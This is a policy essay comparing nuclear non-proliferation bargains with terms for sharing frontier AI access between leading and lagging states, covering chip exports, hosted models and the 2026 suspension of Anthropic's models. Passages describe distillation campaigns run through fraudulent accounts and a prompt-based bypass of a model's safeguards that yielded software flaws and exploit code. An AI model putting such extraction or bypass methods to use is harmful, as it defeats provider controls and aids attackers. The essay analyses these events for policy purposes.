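A grant can also backfire by helping the recipient build what it has renounced. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argues that civilian cooperation leaves behind experts,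 equipment and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a later weapons programme cheaper and more tempting.

Miller cites a similar finding for the IAEA's technical aid. That analysis counts each state's active projects on uranium supply, nuclear fuel and reactors in each year from 1972 to 2000. The predicted chance that a state had a weapons programme in a given year was 0.14 percent with the average number of projects (0.7) and 0.75 percent with 4.1 projects. Part of the link may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has reason to request aid that would help build one. But higher aid also tended to precede new programmes by up to three years, though the evidence for the three-year gap is statistically weak. Once the analysis included IAEA aid, bilateral agreements of the kind Fuhrmann counted no longer had a clear effect.

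In the same data, neither NPT membership nor a defence pact with a nuclear power made a weapons programme less likely, although both are popular explanations of why states forgo nuclear weapons. Both results are hard to interpret, because states choose whether to join the treaty and a formal pact is a crude measure of how protected a government feels.

Miller takes the opposite side on civilian power. He leaves out training and research reactors and looks only at states with power reactors, from 1954 to 2000. His raw figures give the chance that a state would start a weapons programme in any one year, with the number of country-years in brackets:

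| How Miller defines an energy programme | States with one | States without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (592) | 0.25% (5,606) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (780) | 0.20% (5,418) |

The percentages for states with an energy programme represent one new weapons programme in the first row and four in the second, so a single disputed case can change them considerably. Miller then ran nine statistical models, six of which adjust for wealth and industry or for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances. No effect was statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, though seven of the nine estimates were in the direction of fewer weapons programmes. He concedes that his tests have limited power because new weapons programmes are so rare, which means he could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

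Among states that did seek the bomb after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme got it, against three of the eight without one. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50 percent and 28.5 percent. (Miller thinks it should not count, since a foreign consortium only briefly worked on power reactors there.)

Miller attributes the weak link between civilian nuclear power and weapons to detection and the threat of sanctions. A state that buys reactors deals with foreign companies, has visible sites for intelligence agencies to watch, and usually accepts safeguards. It also comes to need foreign fuel, which makes it vulnerable to sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the 1970s the United States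 blocked exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or attached stricter safeguards to them. Miller calls his evidence for both mechanisms preliminary. The risk of detection and sanctions would also give a state determined to cheat a reason to avoid civilian power altogether, as Iraq did in the 1980s, when it acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed while American analysts were looking for a reactor.

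Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts signed agreements, many of which transferred knowledge. More than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller counts large power programmes, which usually needed a steady supply of foreign fuel and parts. They can both be right if knowledge makes weapons easier to build while dependence gives a state more to lose by building them. A leader would then have reason to prefer grants that leave the laggard dependent on continued supply. In Stafford and Trager's model, that same dependence makes hosted AI access unattractive to a laggard.

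### India: access without renunciation

India refused to sign the NPT, objecting that five states could keep weapons that all others had to renounce. It was a dissatisfied power, strong enough to disturb the nuclear order and unhappy with its place in it. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier states responded by creating the NSG, and the American rule of 1978 later ended US fuel shipments to India's Tarapur power station. India built its own reactors, and in 1998 it tested weapons openly. It could then join the treaty only by giving up those weapons, because its first test had come after the 1967 cut-off date.

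On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to seek an exception for India in the NSG, according to the Congressional Research Service. Singh promised to separate India's civilian and military nuclear facilities, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights. The Bush administration's main reason was strategic. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told Congress that India was a rising power and a natural partner, and Fuhrmann interprets the deal as a way to balance China.

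In its separation plan of March 2006, India offered to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards between 2006 and 2014. Four of the 14 were already under safeguards, two were under construction, and eight were new concessions, according to Outlook India, which printed the plan's text. The Congressional Research Service (2006) put the 14 reactors at about 65 percent of India's nuclear output. India argued that the safeguarded share would grow as it imported more reactors, since these would come under safeguards too.

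The other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors, as did India's fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. India kept its arsenal and accepted no limit on warheads or on fissile material for new ones. It would also decide for itself which future reactors were civilian. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) explained that separation was unusually difficult because the weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power and was still "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme".

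India sent the plan to the IAEA on 25 July 2008, as a step toward a safeguards agreement that covers only the facilities on its civilian list. NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In September the NSG granted the waiver, which let its members sell to India without requiring safeguards on all of India's nuclear material.

Critics objected that the deal rewarded a holdout. South Africa had dismantled its bombs and opened its whole programme, while India gained similar access to the civilian market and gave up no weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2005) warned that the proposal could seriously damage American non-proliferation goals and would do little to bring India closer to Washington on other matters. Critics also worried that every tonne of uranium India imported for civilian reactors could free a tonne of its own for weapons, even if inspectors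 accounted for all the imported material.

The argument for the deal is that without it there would probably have been no additional inspection. Thirty years of restrictions had not removed India's weapons, and putting eight more reactors under safeguards had some value. On this view, Washington got partial transparency and a strategic partner, and should not have expected India to give up its weapons as well.

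For AI, the Indian case bears most directly on China, which also has a capable programme and objects to rules it sees as protecting the leaders. Such a state may be able to get access by opening part of its programme, without accepting any limit on development. If other states expect that outcome, they have a reason to build first and negotiate later. One agreement can't show how many governments would reason this way, and India's position as a counterweight to China gave it a bargaining advantage that few states share.

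### How AI differs

Nuclear safeguards depend on a physical material that inspectors can measure. Fissile material is scarce and hard to produce, and inspectors can weigh it and compare the result with a state's records. Model weights are a file, and an inspector who finds one copy still doesn't know how many others exist. Compute is a better counterpart to uranium because advanced chips are physical objects made by a few companies. But counting chips doesn't show what anyone is running on them, whereas inspectors can infer a good deal about what uranium is for from its enrichment level.

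Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A state can generate abundant nuclear electricity without having the plants it would need to make a weapon. With a general-purpose model, the same weights that help an engineer repair faults in a power grid's software may help an attacker find them. A provider can limit what a hosted model will answer, a little like supplying fuel at low enrichment, but the boundary is much less exact. India had trouble separating its civilian and military nuclear programmes even though reactors are physically separate facilities.

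The largest difference is what the laggard gives up. A state that joins the NPT renounces a weapon but keeps its right to develop the underlying technology, a right Iran has cited to justify enriching uranium. A limit on AI development would restrict the useful technology itself, as if the treaty had required states to give up enrichment and buy all their fuel abroad. The NPT has no such requirement, and its record doesn't show that most states would have signed if it had. A leader that asks for such a limit would therefore be demanding more than the nuclear powers did in 1968, and would probably need to offer a firmer promise than Article IV.

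## Forms of AI access and what each gives away

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not specify what help its members would get. An AI agreement would have to be more specific, because "access to AI" could mean anything from a single drug design to a copy of a frontier model. The table lists eight forms of access in rough order of how much control passes from the leading state to the lagging one.

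| Form of access | What the laggard can do | What the provider sees | Can the leader take it back? | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results, such as a drug design | Use the result | Any question the laggard sent | No, but it can withhold later results | The result itself |
| Narrow hosted tools, such as a program that reads medical scans | One kind of task | Requests in that field | Yes, by ending the service | Answers in one field |
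| A hosted older model | Most tasks, at a past level of ability | All requests | Yes | Answers that can help train another model, though dated ones |
| A hosted current model with filters | Most permitted tasks, at the frontier | All requests, including blocked ones | Yes | Up-to-date answers that can help train another model |
| A model run in the laggard's territory under the provider's control | The same tasks, with the data kept at home | Whatever the agreement lets the equipment report | Yes, as long as the controls hold | Answers, and the weights if the protection fails |
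| Chips | Train and run its own models | The sale, and little afterwards | No, but it can stop deliveries, and chips age | Chips that go to forbidden buyers |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model | Nothing | No | The whole model, possibly to third parties |
| Research knowledge | Build new models with the same methods | Nothing | No | Methods that also help with later models |

The biggest difference in what the leader gives away is between the locally run model and the chips. When a leader ends a hosted service, the laggard keeps only the answers it has already received, but it can go on using chips, weights and knowledge after the agreement ends.

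The order of the last three rows depends on what the lagging state lacks. China has many skilled researchers and too few advanced chips, so a large shipment of chips might help it more than a description of someone else's training methods.

Running the model in the laggard's territory would avoid sending hospital records and government queries to a foreign company. But the weights would be in a building that the laggard's police can enter, and the leader would be relying on hardware to keep the weights encrypted and block forbidden uses. It is unclear how long such hardware would withstand attacks by a state's engineers.

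### The terms a leader can adjust

Two agreements could both promise "a hosted model" but give away very different amounts. The benefit-sharing post by michel lists settings a provider could adjust, starting with the model's generation, and suggests offering models one to three generations behind the newest. If governments kept the best systems off the market, even these older models might be better than anything an ordinary customer could buy.

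If the agreement names a particular model, the grant loses value every time the leader makes progress, whereas if it promises access "one generation behind", the laggard's access improves as the frontier advances. The second arrangement resembles the pact in Stafford and Trager's model, except that the laggard can use the technology without learning how to build it.

A provider can narrow the permitted uses by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its answers, or offering a specialised model instead of a general one. Specialised models are easier to test because they can do fewer things. Filters are cruder, and one that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will probably also block some that a hospital laboratory needs to ask.

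The provider can also slow the model down or limit how many copies run at once. A few hundred copies might be enough to help a country's doctors, while a hundred thousand working on chip design would be an industrial research programme. A volume limit lets the leader permit the medical use without the research programme, even if its filters can't reliably distinguish medical questions from military ones.

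Monitoring can mean watching requests as they arrive, auditing them from time to time, or checking almost none of them. Closer monitoring protects the leader but reveals more about the laggard. A foreign company that reads every request from a power-grid operator will learn which parts of the grid have faulty software. A laggard might therefore accept a lower volume limit in return for lighter monitoring.

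Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A lagging state might want the right to fine-tune a model so that it handles the local language and medical practice better. The provider can run this training on its own computers and keep the weights. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the provider would want to check the data and test the altered model before anyone used it.

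### Benefit sharing and power-sharing

In michel's terms, benefit sharing leaves the balance of power between the two states roughly unchanged, while power-sharing significantly strengthens the recipient relative to the provider. michel admits that the line is blurry. Even money, the plainest benefit, starts to look like power if the sums are very large and the provider cannot take them back.

Giving a rival a cyber-defence tool can benefit its public and also change the balance of power. Anthropic says that with its Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If Chinese power companies had similar help, Chinese households would be safer, but American agencies would lose ways of getting into the Chinese grid. The help might also not stay defensive, because a tool that finds flaws can find them in other people's software too.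 Even so, michel suggests offering rivals narrow AI models that favour defence, in return for credible promises to stop some high-risk development and not to steal American weights.

Chips are just as hard to classify. A thousand chips are a benefit when they run a model that answers patients' questions, but they can help train a military model the following month. A leader could try to share computing capacity only for running existing models, but counting the chips delivered would not show whether the recipient was complying.

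The distinction matters because benefits alone may not persuade a state to limit its AI development. According to the post, China probably wouldn't give up its most advanced work for them, since the United States could later break the agreement and keep the technology, leaving China with little in return. The post suggests that Washington might have to share power, for instance by giving other states a say in how it develops and deploys its most advanced models. The post seems right about China's fear, but a government that wants a development limit in order to stay ahead has an obvious reason not to give its rival a say in its decisions.

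### Distillation

Distillation can turn a grant that looks like a benefit into power. A developer collects a strong model's answers to a large number of prompts and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. It can also have the strong model mark the weaker model's attempts or invent tasks for it to practise on. The developer can then gain some of the strong model's abilities without getting its weights, and much faster and more cheaply than by working alone. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions for customers.

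In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using this technique on its model, Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. It gave these details for each laboratory:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought | Anthropic's stated evidence |
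|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive topics that would pass censorship | Shared payment methods and matching activity; data from the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, vision | Data from the requests matched public profiles of senior staff |
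| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Technical traces, plus timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The MiniMax case is the most telling. Anthropic says it noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary business customer might also switch quickly, but the fraudulent accounts and millions of exchanges about the same few abilities make an innocent explanation harder to believe.

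Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence, partly because other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. But it did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. The post also includes no reply from the accused laboratories. In its later policy paper, Anthropic cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" for the country's laboratories, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. These comments suggest the practice is common in China, but they are not admissions by DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

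According to the paper, OpenAI, Google and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, have also publicly condemned such campaigns. The White House science office has issued a memo on the campaigns, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill.

The evidence that the campaigns took place is much stronger than the evidence for how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any model improved, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for only about 1 percent of the total. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for stricter chip controls.

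### Offering hosted access to a rival

Under an agreement, the rival would no longer need false accounts to distill a model. Its universities and companies would use declared accounts, so the provider would know who was sending the queries. Misuse would be easier to attribute but harder to stop, because cutting off a ministry with a treaty right to the service could bring down the agreement, while a company can close a fraudulent account without consequences.

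The agreement's terms would have to help prevent distillation. According to Anthropic, distillation differs from normal use because it involves a huge volume of repetitive requests aimed at a few valuable abilities. Separate volume limits for each hospital or university would make this pattern harder to produce than one large national allowance would. An older model would give away less, and a specialised tool even less. For example, a laboratory that wants to improve its model's coding would learn little from a model that reads medical scans.

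These measures can limit copying, but they can't rule it out while the provider still offers a good service, because a rival can train its own models on the useful answers it receives. A leader should probably assume that a capable rival will learn something from any general model it can use at scale, and should consider this when deciding which model generation to offer and how much use to allow.

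Distillation also weakens a development limit that counts only training compute. If a laboratory can reach a given level of ability with less compute by learning from a stronger model, it can build a more capable system without exceeding the limit. Generous hosted access might therefore undermine a compute limit in the same agreement, unless the agreement also restricted training on the hosted model's answers or tested what the laggard's models could do. But Anthropic points out that effective distillation itself needs a minimum amount of compute. A very strict limit might therefore hold back distillation too.

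### The H200 sales to China

The United States has already applied a generation lag of the kind described above to chips. It had barred sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but after trade talks between the two governments, President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is useful for training AI models and better than the Chinese alternatives, although it is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Trump later said that Blackwell chips might follow once they were no longer the most advanced, which would extend the same approach.

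The terms appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that the US Commerce Department's export-control office published on 15 January. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence. Under the new rule they consider each application on its merits, if the chip stays below set limits on processing power and memory speed and the exporter certifies several things:

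- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, which it can do by sampling.

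Bans on military use still apply. The chips also face a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The rule covers only exports from American soil, as JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* notes, so the chips have to pass through the United States first.

These conditions apply to the seller and the buyer. They do not limit the size of the models that Chinese companies may train with the chips, and they require nothing of the Chinese government. The H200 policy therefore granted conditional access to chips without securing any limit on AI development in return. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control office, defended the policy by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued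 that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, disagreed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He saw no benefit in the sales while American AI companies were short of chips. He thought the sales could give China about as much computing power as it produces in a year, depending on how many chips it ordered.

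### How many chips arrived

Far fewer chips reached mainland China than Washington was willing to sell. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a higher Reuters figure of more than 400,000 for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together.

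By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Another source said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the previous quarter and said that it was no longer shipping these products there. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that the company gave no reason.

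Most of the 600,000 stored chips cannot have been part of that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, unless one of the reported figures is wrong. The $2.4 billion covers Nvidia's whole Hopper family, not just the H200. Even if all of it had come from the stored chips, that would be only $4,000 a chip. A year earlier, the server prices reported by CNA worked out to roughly $37,000 a chip, including the rest of the server.

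Beijing held the chips back even though Chinese companies wanted them. CNA attributes this to a reluctance to depend more on American technology. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them. If so, Beijing was using American technology to help build China's own models while trying to avoid a lasting dependence on it. This fits the earlier inference from Stafford and Trager's model that a laggard will prefer grants that preserve its ability to compete. Beijing may also have been protecting Chinese chipmakers' sales, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

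The American screening of buyers had weaknesses too. Cybernews reported that the New York Times visited the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. The company's owners had ties to an investment firm under American trade restrictions. A condition on who may use a chip does little if the licensing office cannot establish who the buyer is.

### Renting chips abroad

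A company can also rent chips in somebody else's data centre. This gives it more than a hosted model would, because it can train its own models, but less than a chip sale, because it never takes possession of the hardware. For several years, Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models this way in Southeast Asia.

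McGuire said that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at once, whereas a halt to chip exports takes a few years to have its full effect because the customer keeps the chips it has. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, objected that a provider can cut off Chinese customers only if it knows which accounts are Chinese. In a managed-access agreement the users would be declared, so renting out computing capacity would suit a cautious leading state better than selling chips.

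American policy, by contrast, now restricts remote access to advanced chips. Under the export rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The export-control office had previously advised that providing computing capacity did not fall under its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

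During 2026 Washington made it possible to sell China older chips that it could never recall, then restricted the renting of chips that a data centre can switch off. This makes some sense as a way to limit the total compute available to Chinese developers, since the rented chips could be newer and very numerous, but less as a way to keep leverage over them.

The November rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and controlled exports of model weights. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

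### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf states have had access to newer chips than China. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips, provided they met American security and reporting requirements. These figures are purchase limits and do not show how many chips have arrived. Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration never agreed.

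The published conditions cover the security of the chips, not the size of the models that the Gulf companies may train. Because the threshold in the November 2026 rule applies to data centres everywhere, a Gulf operator would now also need Washington's permission to rent a large block of American chips to a Chinese company, even if the chips were already installed. Washington is thus mainly demanding that its Gulf partners keep the technology from China. A Gulf government that agrees loses some Chinese business but keeps its own AI programme intact, so this is a much easier promise to make than accepting a development limit.

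## Conditions on access and the power to withdraw it

A Gulf government's promise to keep American chips from China is one condition on access. A complete condition specifies who qualifies for access, which uses it forbids, what counts as a breach, who decides whether one has happened, and what follows. Suppose an agreement gives a lagging state's power-grid operator a hosted model that finds software flaws. The operator may scan only its own software. A breach could mean an attempt, recorded in the provider's logs, to scan a system outside an agreed list. A joint panel might have five days to decide whether the attempt was deliberate. It could then issue a warning, allow fewer requests a day, suspend the service until the operator fixes the problem, or terminate it. If the agreement leaves any of this vague, the provider will probably decide it alone, since it controls the computers.

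The power to withdraw access protects the provider but makes the access unsafe to depend on. A leading state would be reckless to offer a powerful model that it could not withdraw from a user who was attacking others. But a hospital network that reorganises its work around the model has to plan for losing it suddenly if foreign officials change their minds. The network could pay for a backup system, but that would reduce the value of the access.

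### The suspension of June 2026

In early April 2026 about 50 organisations began using a model called Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

Anthropic's announcement of 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), names Mythos Preview as the model Europe received that day. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, says that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Claude Mythos 5. That cannot be right, because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June.

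It is less clear whether ENISA ever used the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency was about to join, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. But two weeks later the EU was still seeking access to Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. On 1 July a European Commission spokesperson still hoped to "intensify" talks about it. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, so ENISA may have had an invitation but no working account.

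Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

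Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that all the company's other models stayed available, which appears to include Mythos Preview. A European body that had received Mythos Preview may therefore have kept it throughout, so the common story that Europe gained access on 2 June and lost it ten days later is doubtful.

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed a plan with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to give select "trusted partners" access to advanced American models despite the restrictions on foreigners. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. The next day, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), in the conservative American outlet Human Events, relayed a report that the allies would get no access.

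On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to other American partners and to international ones. Foreign defenders therefore waited longer than American ones for the model most useful to them.

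In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported that the Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again.

The order was precise only about who had to lose access. It selected users by nationality rather than conduct, and nobody has publicly accused a foreign user of a breach. One department decided alone and went straight to suspension. Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and the government had not disclosed the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. The terms for restoring service applied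 to the company, so a foreign hospital or ministry could do nothing to regain access sooner.

The episode is weak evidence about long-term dependence, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days. It may also understate how easily a leader could cut off a foreign state under a managed-access agreement. In June American customers lost the service too, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. Under an agreement with declared users, the provider could cut off one country and leave everyone else connected. Withdrawal would then harm the leader less, so the lagging state would have more reason to fear it.

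### The security case for the order

The government has not published its reasoning, but Anthropic's account explains much of it. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 made the same underlying model available to anyone, with only safeguards blocking those abilities. Researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

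Officials who learned of this could not be sure how much else the method would unlock. If it unlocked everything, attackers could have found more flaws in American banks and power companies each day, and a later suspension would not have taken that knowledge away. Suspending first and testing afterwards is reasonable in that position, and a notice period would have given attackers a reason to hurry. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration's AI policy, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate.

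The later tests make this order harder to defend. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged both its old and its new safeguards extremely strong. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so its agreement counts for more, but the public knows of it only through Anthropic.

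A ban based on nationality is also a poor match for the danger, because the bypass would have worked just as well for an American criminal. Export controls may simply have been the fastest legal tool available.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the method. States could write a similar scale into an agreement. The provider might have two weeks to repair the safeguard if the score is low, and only the highest score would justify immediate suspension. The Amazon method would probably have scored low, at least on what it added to existing tools.

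Anthropic's repair, a new filter, blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. A recipient that regains access can therefore find the service somewhat worse than before.

### What became of the trusted partners

"Trusted partners" also has a domestic meaning in American policy. On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It invites developers to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and to choose those partners together with the government. The order states that nothing in the section containing this invitation authorises compulsory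 licensing. As Just Security pointed out, the order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long the early access lasts.

This domestic scheme went ahead. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). It released them broadly only after the administration approved this in July. Two people familiar with the matter then told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases by private companies. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Confusion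 Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that companies were eager to join the programme, though outsiders did not understand it.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that a scheme for foreign states like the one discussed at Evian had been adopted. Access had narrowed in some respects. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, until American agencies had finished their own tests, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain US organisations, but AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

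In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments. The following month, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to act together against theft and smuggling, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) mentions no promise of access to models. Britain and Japan were the only other G7 members to sign. Some allies may have a private understanding with the United States, but a government cannot safely rely on one for its hospital systems if it cannot cite it in public.

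### Tarapur and the fuel bank

Nuclear suppliers and their customers have faced the same dilemma. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, India. India accepted safeguards there and agreed to run the reactors only on American fuel. When Washington applied its 1978 export law to Tarapur, India replied that a new American law could not change an existing agreement.

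President Carter approved a further shipment in 1980. The House of Representatives voted to block it, but the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over as supplier, with safeguards still in place, and the reactors kept running.

India had leverage in this dispute because Tarapur's spent fuel contained plutonium, and India argued that it would be free to reprocess that fuel if the United States stopped deliveries. A state with hosted AI access has no leverage that immediate. It could abandon its limit on AI development, but that would threaten the leader only after months or years of work. India remembered the dispute when it reopened nuclear trade with the United States. Its 2006 separation plan recorded American support for a fuel reserve large enough to protect its reactors against supply interruptions throughout their lifetime.

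The IAEA now owns a smaller reserve for any state that qualifies. Its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its uranium in 2019, holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about one full load for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. Donors paid for it with $150 million. A state may buy from the bank under these rules:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
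- It has a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board has no unresolved question about its compliance.
- It pays the market price in advance, so that the agency can refill the bank.

The IAEA's director general applies these rules, so the supplier that cut the state off cannot veto the sale. The buyer does not have to renounce enrichment. But one reactor load would not supply a large nuclear industry for long, and no state is known to have used the bank. India could not use it because its safeguards agreement covers only civilian facilities.

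### What could replace a stockpile

A reserve suits nuclear fuel because a reactor needs new fuel only every year or two, and uranium works as well after ten years in storage as it did at first. A lagging state can't stockpile a hosted model's answers, because it doesn't know what it will need to ask. It would instead have to secure a model and the computers to run it.

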